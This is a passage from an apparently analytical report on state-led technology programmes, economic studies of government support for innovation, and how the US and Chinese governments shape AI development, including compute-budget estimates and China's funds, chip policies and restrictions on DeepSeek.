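The FGCS project also has defenders. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say its purpose was basic research for the international community and never Japan's industrial competitiveness. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought its economic impact was probably close to zero, but that it was too soon to judge basic research by that measure. Bibel's point about timing is fair. Nakamura and Shibuya's claim about purpose is harder to accept in full, since MITI had asked companies to help pay for the project.

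The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. DARPA planned to spend $600 million over five years on vision, speech, language and reasoning, with showcase projects that included a self-driving military vehicle. Cusumano wrote in 1989 that the initiative seemed to be meeting its targets more slowly than ICOT, except in parallel computing. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the extra spending over the decade at about $1 billion.

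DARPA spread its money across universities and companies, whereas MITI put most of its researchers in one institute. Both fell far short of their goals for machine intelligence. This suggests that they failed less because of how they organised the work than because nobody yet knew how to build such machines.

### SEMATECH and Operation Warp Speed

Shared laboratories can have trouble even without a government in charge. A group of American electronics firms founded the Microelectronics and Computer Corporation in 1983, and its budget reached $70 million a year. Cusumano reports that members disagreed about what to study and did not always send their best people. By 1988, only about 30 percent of the corporation's researchers came from member firms.

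SEMATECH was a consortium of 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987. The Defense Department paid about half its costs because it feared depending on Japanese chips. Members were reluctant to share their manufacturing secrets, so SEMATECH moved away from joint production methods and towards helping their equipment suppliers. All the members wanted better equipment and could get it this way without revealing much.

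American chipmakers regained ground in the early 1990s, and SEMATECH's supporters credited it with part of the recovery. The recovery alone doesn't show how much SEMATECH contributed, because other events may also have helped. Japan's economy slumped in the same years, Korean firms took memory-chip sales from Japanese ones, and demand for American processors grew with the personal computer. A trade agreement with Japan had also come into force in 1986.

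Through Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, the US government supported rival companies without trying to merge them. It backed six COVID-19 vaccine candidates using three kinds of technology. It paid for factories and doses before trials had shown which vaccines worked, so companies could start manufacturing early without bearing the full loss if a vaccine failed. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020. Two of the six candidates never received American authorisation, a risk the government had accepted in return for speed.

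The terms varied between companies. Moderna took public money for development. Pfizer declined it but agreed in July 2020 to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, with payment after authorisation and delivery. For Pfizer, the government acted mainly as a guaranteed customer. The companies kept their patents and could sell the vaccines abroad, unlike DuPont with its plutonium.

### What separated success from failure

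Funding alone doesn't explain why some state-directed programmes succeed more than others. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis cost an average of $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980, in 2008 dollars. Apollo's annual average was the same, though the energy programmes took a smaller share of the economy at their peak. Observers have generally judged the energy programmes less successful than Apollo.

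One difference between the Moon programme and the energy programmes was the target. NASA had to land someone on the Moon, and it could tell whether it had succeeded. The energy programmes were supposed to produce energy that was clean, affordable and reliable, and progress on one of these aims could set back another.

The projects also differed in who wanted the result. The Army wanted the bomb and NASA wanted the Moon rocket, regardless of what a private customer would have paid. New energy technology, however, had to compete with oil. Falling oil prices in the 1980s helped end the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that backed large fuel projects too risky for industry. In Japan's Fifth Generation project, the government paid for a computer that neither it nor industry had much use for.

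The successful programmes also started from better-understood science. Physicists had known about nuclear fission since the end of 1938, and rockets had already reached space when Apollo began. Vaccine researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years. The engineering was still uncertain, as DuPont's pessimism shows, but the builders knew what kind of device they were trying to make.

The evidence for rivalry among contractors is weaker. DuPont had no competitor in large-scale plutonium production. Companies competed for Apollo contracts, but NASA did not pay two of them to build the same Moon rocket. The Manhattan Project had competing methods instead, with plants for three ways of enriching uranium as well as for producing plutonium. Only Warp Speed had firms compete directly to develop the same product. Trying several methods may matter more than having several firms, although separate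 firms can more easily keep disagreeing about the method.

Private firms or people on loan from them did much of the work in every case, including the ones people remember as triumphs of the state. The Manhattan Project and Apollo combined government goals and money with private management and staff, and the government did not take over DuPont, Boeing or IBM. They are better precedents for large government contracts than for a centralised project.

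### What a Manhattan-scale budget would buy

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how large an AI model the United States could train with a budget on this scale. It measures size by the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which was about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The estimate has three steps.

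1. **Budget.** At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US economic output in a year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA peaked at about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the larger figure and assume the government spends it every year for three years.
2. **Chips.** They assume that 80 percent of the money buys hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar, and they expect this to improve by 30 percent a year.
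3. **Training.** The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of their full speed. Less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

Together these give:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

That is nearly 6,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. But the $244 billion covers all of NASA's activities, and the Congressional Research Service puts Apollo alone at 0.4 percent of economic output, the same as the Manhattan Project. That share would be $122 billion a year, which halves the result to about 6 × 10²⁸ operations. This is still about 150 times the computation Berg and Ho give for xAI's Grok 3, the largest known training run when they wrote.

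Berg and Ho also add up the AI chips they expect to be in the United States by the end of 2027. The total is equivalent to 27 million H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two results.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could find this much power, since companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and officials could put the project's orders first.

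The budget looks less extraordinary when compared with private spending. Berg and Ho projected that US purchases of AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year without a national project. Spending has since grown quickly. In early 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Google's parent, Alphabet, forecast at least $175 billion. Not all of that was for AI, but the total was three times a Manhattan-scale annual budget. Anthropic's share sale in November raised about two-thirds of such a budget.

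A national project's main contribution would be to gather chips in one place. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Many of those chips would otherwise run models for paying customers or train competing models, so the country would have to give up some of that work.

The estimate describes what is physically possible under favourable conditions. Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support, and they leave out the price increases that such a large buyer would cause. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Labs also need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one, and more money cannot remove all of that delay. The calculation also does not show how much more capable the resulting model would be.

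### Why AI fits the analogy poorly

Hastings-Woodhouse calls the state's small role in AI a departure from its role in nuclear weapons and space exploration. The difference is mainly in who pays and who sets the goals, since private companies did much of the work on those earlier technologies too.

Plutonium had no market in 1942, and no investor would have paid for a Moon landing in 1961, so the government had to create those industries or at least finance them. AI labs already have investors and millions of customers, so public money would add less than it did to Apollo, and a secret project would interrupt a business that helps pay for the research. A lab with other buyers also has less reason than DuPont did to accept a one-dollar fee and hand over its inventions to the government.

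The target is also less settled. A test can show whether a bomb works, but researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. Staying ahead of China is no better a target because it has no end point. A government could spend heavily for years without knowing whether it had finished, or it could fix a definition early and repeat ICOT's mistake of planning around one method.

The analogy fits some parts of AI development better than others. Building data centres, power plants and secure facilities is mostly known engineering with measurable targets, much like the construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford. A government could also order a specific system for its own use. Research into new kinds of model is closer to the Fifth Generation project, except that developers now have methods that work and can expect more compute to improve them, at least for a while.

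### How much six cases can show

Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a clear target from that of a single buyer, because the programmes with one often had the other. The cases were also chosen because they are famous, and famous programmes tend to be those with spectacular results. Many ordinary programmes that succeeded or failed quietly are missing from the discussion.

Cusumano's survey covers a series of Japanese software projects, which partly guards against generalising from the best-known one. In 1966, MITI backed a joint company to write a common programming language for incompatible computers, but dissolved it six years later without having produced the language. A later programme spent 7.5 billion yen on software tools, but built them around an unpopular language and a way of working that was becoming outdated. A ten-year project on recognising images and Japanese characters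 did better, and helped Toshiba and Fujitsu make machines that read postal addresses. Cusumano concludes that none of the government-led projects changed software practice nearly as much as companies' own efforts. But he also credits government-sponsored projects with improving Japanese firms' computer hardware, so results varied even within one country and ministry.

Nobody knows what would have happened without these programmes. A private Moon landing in 1969 is hard to imagine. The vaccine case is much less clear, since Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed theirs without Warp Speed's development money. Without a guaranteed American order, they might have finished at about the same time or built less manufacturing capacity.

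## Statistical studies of what government support does to innovation

For every subsidy, economists ask what the recipient would have done without it, as one might ask about Pfizer and its guaranteed American order. The main obstacle is selection, since governments may fund industries that would have done well anyway. Researchers therefore look for support that varied for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects, such as a war or a foreign rival's progress.

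Most of this research concerns money, contracts and data, so it is evidence about inducing firms rather than compelling them.

### Whether public research money replaces private money

Government funding for research might only replace money that firms would have spent themselves, so that total research hardly rises. Economists call this crowding out. In the opposite case, called crowding in, public money makes private research more worthwhile, for instance by paying for a laboratory that a firm can then use to develop its own products.

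Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, looked for both effects in data on industries across the OECD's mostly rich member countries and in separate data on individual French firms. Defence research is by far the largest public subsidy for innovation in many of these countries. It also helps researchers avoid the selection problem, because defence budgets rise and fall largely with military and political events, and some industries, such as aerospace, gain more than others when they rise. Moretti and colleagues predicted from this pattern how defence research money would change in each industry, then used only the predicted changes to estimate the effect on private research. Economists call such a predictor an instrumental variable.

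They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research, an effect called crowding in. If a government funds $100 million of an industry's research and firms fund $200 million, another $10 million of public money would bring in $10 million to $12 million of private money. The additional private research also raised productivity.

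The method assumes that a defence build-up affects private research only through research funding. But a government that pays for research on fighter aircraft usually plans to buy the aircraft too, and firms may spend their own money on research to win those orders. The estimate may therefore include some of the effect of expected government purchases. It is also an average across established industries, where a firm can usually hire more researchers. If a government and private AI labs were competing for the same few experts, more of the public money might go into higher salaries.

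### Wartime research contracts and the space race

Before the Second World War, the US government funded little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, its new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

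For *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat collected the records of all the contracts issued by the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and the patents that came from them. They grouped patents into clusters by county and technology, then compared clusters by the share of their 1940s patents that OSRD had funded. Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in funded and unfunded clusters. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than unfunded ones. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research, was an extreme case. Its electronics patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back, but by 1960 it had reached ten times its pre-war level.

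OSRD closed after the war, yet the gap between the clusters kept growing. Gross and Sampat attribute this to new firms starting up or moving in, and to inventors benefiting from having others nearby. They found that the original contractors and patents building directly on OSRD inventions couldn't explain the growth. Later federal money helped, but the growth didn't depend on it. Employment and the number of new firms also rose in related local industries.

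The weak point is that OSRD backed technologies that officials expected to matter and people who seemed best able to develop them, rather than choosing contractors at random. The similar pre-war trends are reassuring, but the promise of electronics in 1940 might not yet have shown up in patents. Gross and Sampat also found that American patenting in OSRD's technologies grew faster than foreign patenting after the war, so a worldwide boom in electronics cannot be the whole explanation. However, the war had damaged laboratories and factories in many other countries, which makes foreign inventors an imperfect comparison.

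The space race produced less impressive results. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied its effect on American manufacturing, using data from 1947 to 1992. Because NASA might have favoured counties that were already growing, they used declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which counties had specialised in space-relevant technologies before the race began (American Economic Association, *Research Highlights Podcast*). When Soviet progress prompted Washington to spend more, these places stood to gain for reasons that had little to do with their economic outlook.

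Research by NASA's contractors increased output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing. But Kantor and Whalley describe the programme's economic effects as only modest, and in their 2023 working paper they judged them similar to those of other government spending. Supporters of public research usually expect larger effects, because new knowledge can spread to firms that didn't pay for it. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, contrasts the findings with the long-held belief that the space race was a main cause of broad American growth. Kantor and Whalley's conclusions have become more cautious since a 2022 version of the work, which Gross and Sampat cited for its large estimate of how much output each dollar of public research generated.

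Kantor and Whalley focus on manufacturing, which leaves out services such as satellite communications and weather forecasting. Counties that were good at space technology may also have won orders for missiles and military aircraft in the same years, which would make it harder to separate the effect of NASA's money from that of military spending.

One possible reason for the difference between the two programmes is that wartime electronics went into many civilian products, while a Moon rocket had one customer. The two studies also emphasise different outcomes, patents and factory output, and a county can double its patents without doubling its factory output. AI's range of uses is more like that of electronics, which favours the more optimistic result. However, OSRD funded research when federal support barely existed, and today's AI labs need public money far less.

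Senator Harley Kilgore complained at the time that OSRD's money went mainly to big business and a handful of universities, and that many contracts let the recipients keep the patents. Gross and Sampat found that the programme widened the differences in inventiveness between regions, which partly supports his first complaint.

### Government data and Chinese facial recognition

A government can also help an AI firm by giving it data. Firms that supply facial-recognition systems to Chinese police agencies often gain access to surveillance video, which they can use to train their software. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether this access also helps the firms develop products for private customers.

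Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman estimated how much data each police contract offered, based on the agency's capacity to collect surveillance video. As part of a method called triple differences, they compared the change in a firm's software output after a data-rich contract with the change after a data-scarce one. Both kinds of contract bring revenue and prestige, so those effects should largely cancel out. Comparing firms with and without police contracts would have mixed the effect of the data with the effects of revenue, prestige and political connections.

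Firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. A 2021 version of the study found that these firms also produced more software for the government, so the commercial products did not simply displace government work.

The police do not award contracts at random. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest leads Chinese authorities to buy more facial-recognition technology. Agencies with many cameras may also be in richer cities, where a supplier can find more private customers. Comparing contracts removes some of these differences, but perhaps not all. The number of software products is also a poor measure of their quality.

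Facial recognition is an unusually favourable case for state support, because the government has far more of the relevant data than any firm. Large language models learn mainly from text and code, and labs can collect much of this without government help. Government data might matter more for AI systems in medicine or defence. The 2021 version also warns that a surveillance state's demand can distort innovation, take resources from other uses and infringe civil liberties, even if it promotes growth.

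### State investors and the firms they attract

Chinese government venture capital funds invested $912 billion over a decade, with AI as a particular target, according to City AM's *Why doesn’t the UK government run its own venture capital funds*. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared these funds with private ones. The government funds spread their money over more of the country and chose AI firms with weaker track records, including less software already in production. These firms then grew faster than those the private funds had chosen.

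Private investors often followed the government into AI firms. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that 71 percent of AI firms with both government and private investors received government money first. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government investment can signal a firm's quality to private funds that know little about it.

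These patterns do not prove that the money caused the growth. Weaker firms can grow faster in percentage terms without catching up, because a firm with two products doubles its output by adding two more, while a firm with twenty must add twenty. Officials may also have picked firms they expected to become government suppliers. The order of investment is ambiguous too, because private funds may just prefer to wait until a firm is older. The Stanford brief says it remains unclear whether the results justify such large investments.

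Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, ran an experiment to test whether private investment firms in China want the state's money. These firms raise capital from outside investors and put it into growing companies. The researchers worked with a leading service provider in the industry to survey the firms and the outside investors, who together managed nearly $1 trillion. Each participant rated profiles of invented partners, whose characteristics the researchers varied at random. To encourage honest answers, the researchers promised to introduce participants to real partners who matched their preferences.

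Randomisation solves the selection problem here. Profiles with government ties don't otherwise differ systematically from those without, so if firms rate them lower, the ties must be the reason. The average firm did rate them lower, and would have given up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid government-linked capital, according to SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* The best-performing private firms disliked it most. The dislike was weaker when the investor had ties to local rather than provincial or central government, and government-owned firms showed no such dislike. In further surveys, political interference in decisions was the leading reason for the dislike.

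The experiment measured what firms prefer, not how they perform after taking state money. A firm that dislikes government capital may still accept it if other money is scarce, and this has probably become more common. State-backed investors' share of the money in yuan-denominated funds rose from 20 percent in 2014 to 41 percent in 2023, according to a partner at the investment bank Lighthouse Capital, in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, used data on all Chinese venture deals and found that after 2014, government venture investment gradually came to grow faster than private investment.

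Beraja and colleagues examined how funds choose AI companies, while Colonnelli and colleagues examined how fund managers choose investors. Their results are compatible. State funds may end up with less proven companies partly because officials look for neglected ones, which would make state money useful, and partly because stronger companies have other offers, which would limit what state money could achieve. DeepSeek's second funding round shows that leading firms do not always refuse state money, though one lab is not enough to establish how common this is.

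### A cross-country study of two countries

The claim that state support explains leadership in AI as a whole has a much weaker statistical basis. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes *Pathways to Technological Hegemony*, a 2026 paper by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra. They compared the United States and China using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of yes-or-no conditions accompany an outcome. They scored each country on five conditions: regulatory policy, government investment, private sector dynamism, military integration and dependence on foreign semiconductors. They concluded that government investment and military integration were "the most decisive factors".

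In this method, a condition is necessary if every country with the outcome has it, and sufficient if every country with the condition has the outcome. Both countries in the sample are AI leaders, so any trait they share, such as having nuclear weapons or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, passes the test for necessity. No condition can fail the test for sufficiency, because the sample contains no country that fell behind. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and two countries can cover at most two of them.

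The result depends heavily on how the researchers scored each country. They found that a dynamic private sector was not essential, which implies that they scored at least one of the two leaders, presumably China, as lacking one. Yet the consultancy BCG (2026) describes a Chinese industry with many competing developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax. If the researchers had scored China as having a dynamic private sector, it would have looked as necessary as government investment. The semiconductor scores are also debatable. The paper treats China as less dependent on foreign chips than the United States, although DeepSeek trained its V4 model at least partly on chips designed by the American company Nvidia.

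Oliveira, Onuki and Lyra acknowledge that later work should add other AI powers, such as the European Union, Japan and India. This would help, especially if some countries had spent heavily on AI and its military uses without producing a leading lab, but it would not increase the number of leaders. With only two leading countries, a large population, abundant talent or a huge domestic market could explain the outcome as well as state spending does. Causation could also run the other way, since strong AI firms give a country's armed forces more reason to use AI and its government more reason to invest.

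### The gap between the United States and China

Direct comparisons of the two countries show a large American advantage in investment and compute. BCG's 2026 figures include the following.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2025 | More than $400 billion | $63 billion |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | More than 50 gigawatts | 31 gigawatts |
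| Computing power suited to AI, relative to China | About 8 | 1 |
| Price of the top model per million tokens, May 2026 | $11.25 (GPT-5.5) | $1.71 (Kimi K2.6) |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. BCG expected capital spending by the American companies to exceed $800 billion in 2026. American start-ups had also raised about $380 billion in AI-related venture capital since 2023. The figures for data centres and AI computing power differ so much because many data centres do ordinary work without advanced AI chips. The eight-to-one ratio comes from the research group Exponential View, which converted each country's stock of chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

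The gap between the models is much smaller. Oliveira, Onuki and Lyra cite scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. The best American models led the best Chinese ones by about 9 percent in early 2024 and by less than 2 percent a year later. However, users voting on everyday questions may not notice a difference that is large on difficult tasks. BCG judged that top Chinese models had kept up with the American leaders since January 2025. In December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were still some months behind the strongest American models, a lag that can matter a good deal when models improve quickly.

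The American lead in compute doesn't prove the strength of private capital, nor does China's ability to stay close with an eighth of the AI computing power prove the strength of state coordination. American export controls and Chinese policy each account for some of the compute gap. BCG reports that China has not let ByteDance and other large firms deploy high-end chips even as Washington has allowed more exports, and that state-funded data centres must now use domestic chips. The Chinese state may therefore be reducing the country's compute now in the hope of building a stronger chip industry later.

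Investment figures are also a poor measure of how private a system is. BCG's venture capital data for China, for example, include government funds. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Chinese industrial policy builds real productive capacity but lowers firms' market value, and that access to American capital markets partly makes up for this. If so, a low valuation may understate what a Chinese firm can produce, and some of the money behind Chinese AI may be American. Model prices are just as hard to interpret, because a low price may reflect efficient engineering, thin profit margins or both.

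The United States and China also learn from each other. Moretti and colleagues found that when one government funds more research in an industry, private firms in the same industry abroad do more research too. If this holds for AI, public money in each country has helped labs in the other, so the gap between American and Chinese models can't measure what either government achieved at home. Comparing labs within one country would be a better test. For example, researchers could compare Chinese labs that had to switch to domestic chips with similar labs that didn't have to, before and after the requirement took effect.

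## How China steers its AI firms

The Chinese government steers AI firms that it mostly doesn't own. It sets goals, supplies money and compute, requires state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, and limits whose money the firms may take and where some of their researchers may travel.

### Plans and named champions

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its aim was for China to become a global AI leader by 2030, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*. The plan also set a 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates, for the core AI industry.

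The Ministry of Science and Technology named champion firms and assigned each a field: self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. The ministry added SenseTime for computer vision in 2018 and ten more firms, including Huawei, in 2019. It expected the champions to share tools with smaller companies.

The list was a poor guide to which firms would lead in 2026. Alibaba became a major developer of language models, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist when the list was made. However, the ministry chose firms for particular applications, and American sanctions in 2019 hurt several of them, including SenseTime and iFlytek.

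The plan may have mattered more to local officials than to the national champions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy, argued in 2018 that such plans mainly signal to mayors and governors what Beijing wants. These officials then compete to deliver it with local government money and land.

The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 puts more emphasis on using AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target of more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The document is addressed to provincial governments and ministries, and mostly uses the verbs "encourage" and "support" when it discusses firms. It also calls for more open-source development,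 better-coordinated compute, government purchasing and long-term investment. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* notes that the policy emphasises state capital but also welcomes private capital.

On 12 March 2026, China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes it as a high-level document that informs more detailed policies on industry, science, trade and investment. Specialists disagree about how much it commits to AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" for AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given that Chinese developers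 had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS expected a big bet on AI in areas such as robots, but warned that wholehearted state support would not guarantee success.

### State funds

A Chinese guidance fund usually invests through other funds. A city might put 200 million yuan into a 1 billion yuan fund, and a professional manager would raise the rest and choose the companies. In return, the city often requires the manager to invest a multiple of its contribution locally. If the multiple is 1.5, at least 300 million yuan has to go to firms that are in the city or willing to move there. The city can steer five times its own money towards a chosen sector this way, but the local requirement gives the manager a reason to pass over a better company elsewhere.

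The central government runs larger funds of its own. The most relevant to AI are these:

| Fund | Started | Size | Source of money and manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, first phase | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | Finance ministry and state companies; managed by Sino IC Capital |
| National chip fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Finance ministry, local governments and state companies; managed by Sino IC Capital |
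| National chip fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Finance ministry, state banks and other state investors; several managers |
| National AI fund | 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Third phase of the chip fund; managed by Guozhi Investment in Shanghai |

In March 2025 officials also announced a national venture capital guidance fund, which they expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan of local and private money over its 20-year life.

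The chip funds helped build factories but had serious problems with corruption. In 2022 investigators detained several executives connected with the first two phases. The AI fund that followed is small by the standards of private technology companies. In February 2025 Alibaba alone promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than six times the AI fund's entire capital.

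### Golden shares and party committees

A golden share is a small state holding with special rights. In the usual Chinese arrangement, a state entity buys about 1 percent of a technology company's operating subsidiary and gains the right to appoint a director. In 2021 a state-owned entity bought such a stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and filled one of its three board seats. State entities took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and the social network Weibo.

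The director can see plans early and object to them inside the company, so a 1 percent holding can give the state far more influence than its size suggests. Officials used the first golden shares mainly to supervise news, video and social media. Golden shares also matter for AI, because ByteDance makes China's popular Doubao chatbot and the authorities treat a chatbot's answers as content. But a golden share does little to help the state decide which research a lab should pursue.

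The Communist Party also has organisations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three party members work, and large technology firms generally have a party committee. In a state-owned company, the committee considers major decisions before the board does, but a private firm's committee has no general right to do so. It organises party members, passes on policy and gives the party a contact inside management, often a senior manager who serves as the committee's secretary.

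The party committee's influence is hard to measure because a manager who follows party policy might be obeying the committee, anticipating a regulator's demands or seeking a government contract. The committee can also give the firm a way to put its case to officials.

### Cheap compute and pressure to buy domestic chips

Many Chinese cities reduce the cost of compute with vouchers. In Shenzhen, for example, a company can reclaim up to half the cost of renting compute to train a large model, or up to 60 percent if it is a start-up. The city budgets up to 500 million yuan a year for this. The central government's "East-West Compute Transfer" programme encourages data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper, to serve the richer east.

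Some subsidies favour Chinese hardware. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres using domestic chips. Facilities with foreign chips did not qualify. Domestic chips generally use more electricity for the same work, so the discount partly offset a cost that government policy had created.

The government also applies more direct pressure. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large firms including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. An AI lab may lose performance or time by switching to domestic chips, but chipmakers such as Huawei gain customers and engineers who can help improve their software.

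According to the USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), China's leaders have put less pressure on AI labs over their training methods than over the use of domestic hardware. One such method is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which American companies have accused several Chinese labs of doing on a large scale.

### Local duplication and the crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Competition between local governments can lead to duplicate projects. A mayor wants a data centre or chip factory for the tax revenue and jobs it brings the city, even if the neighbouring city has just built one. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that China had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. It cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. Many centres were in the wrong place or poorly suited to running models for users,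 so China could have idle data centres while being short of advanced compute.

The central government knows that local governments are duplicating one another's efforts. In January 2025 the State Council told them not to set up investment funds to attract companies to their area. That July, President Xi Jinping asked why every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. These interventions suggest that Beijing had trouble controlling the competition its own plans had encouraged. Duplication isn't always wasteful, though, because several cities trying similar policies may discover which version works.

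Beijing has also damaged the private companies it wanted to lead in technology. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, and in July they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York. That month the government banned profit-making in much of the private tutoring industry. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

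The government had serious reasons for some of these measures. Alibaba had forced merchants to sell only on its platform, and Ant's lending raised financial risks. But investors could not easily predict which business the government would target next, and that uncertainty discouraged investment in companies that had done nothing wrong. In *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2024) found that venture investment in platform-related businesses fell relative to other sectors after China issued its antitrust guidelines for platforms. Comparing sectors helps separate the effect of regulation from the effects of the pandemic and the property slump, which hurt the whole economy.

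The effect on AI is less clear. Alibaba and Tencent had less reason to make large, risky investments just as language models were becoming important. But some capital and talent may have moved from shopping and tutoring apps to chips, robots and AI, which officials favoured. By February 2025 Xi was meeting leading private entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

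### DeepSeek before the state took an interest

Liang made money by using computers to trade shares. High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang co-founded in Hangzhou, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China. In 2023 Liang founded DeepSeek to pursue AGI. The lab used High-Flyer's money and hardware. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that DeepSeek long refused outside capital.

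DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, based on an assumed rental price for 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The estimate excluded earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Even so, V3 was unusually cheap for its quality.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek followed with R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, and published its weights. The company's app soon became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss of any company.

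No state fund had chosen DeepSeek, and the ministry had not included it in any of its champion programmes. The state still contributed indirectly by paying for the universities that trained most of the firm's researchers and for much of the infrastructure the firm used. Many other firms had access to such support, so it does not explain why DeepSeek succeeded.

### Travel limits and Huawei chips

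DeepSeek's success soon brought restrictions. In March 2025, The Information, citing three people familiar with the company, reported that executives had barred some research staff from travelling abroad freely. Two other people said the Zhejiang provincial government was screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that staff had to hand in their passports, and that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities gave the order.

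By May 2026, the travel restrictions had spread to other private labs. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes employers collecting the passports of researchers whose work might involve state or commercial secrets. Some firms presented this as company policy, others as official guidance. In late April, China's main planning agency and other bodies had also told firms including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital unless they had clearance.

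These reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and no published order explains the travel rules. But several news organisations have described similar practices at different firms, so the rules are unlikely to be one company's own policy. An informal restriction leaves a researcher with no written decision to challenge.

DeepSeek's work with Huawei shows the limits of state influence. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training kept failing, even with a team of Huawei engineers at DeepSeek's office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (running the finished model). The problems helped delay the release.

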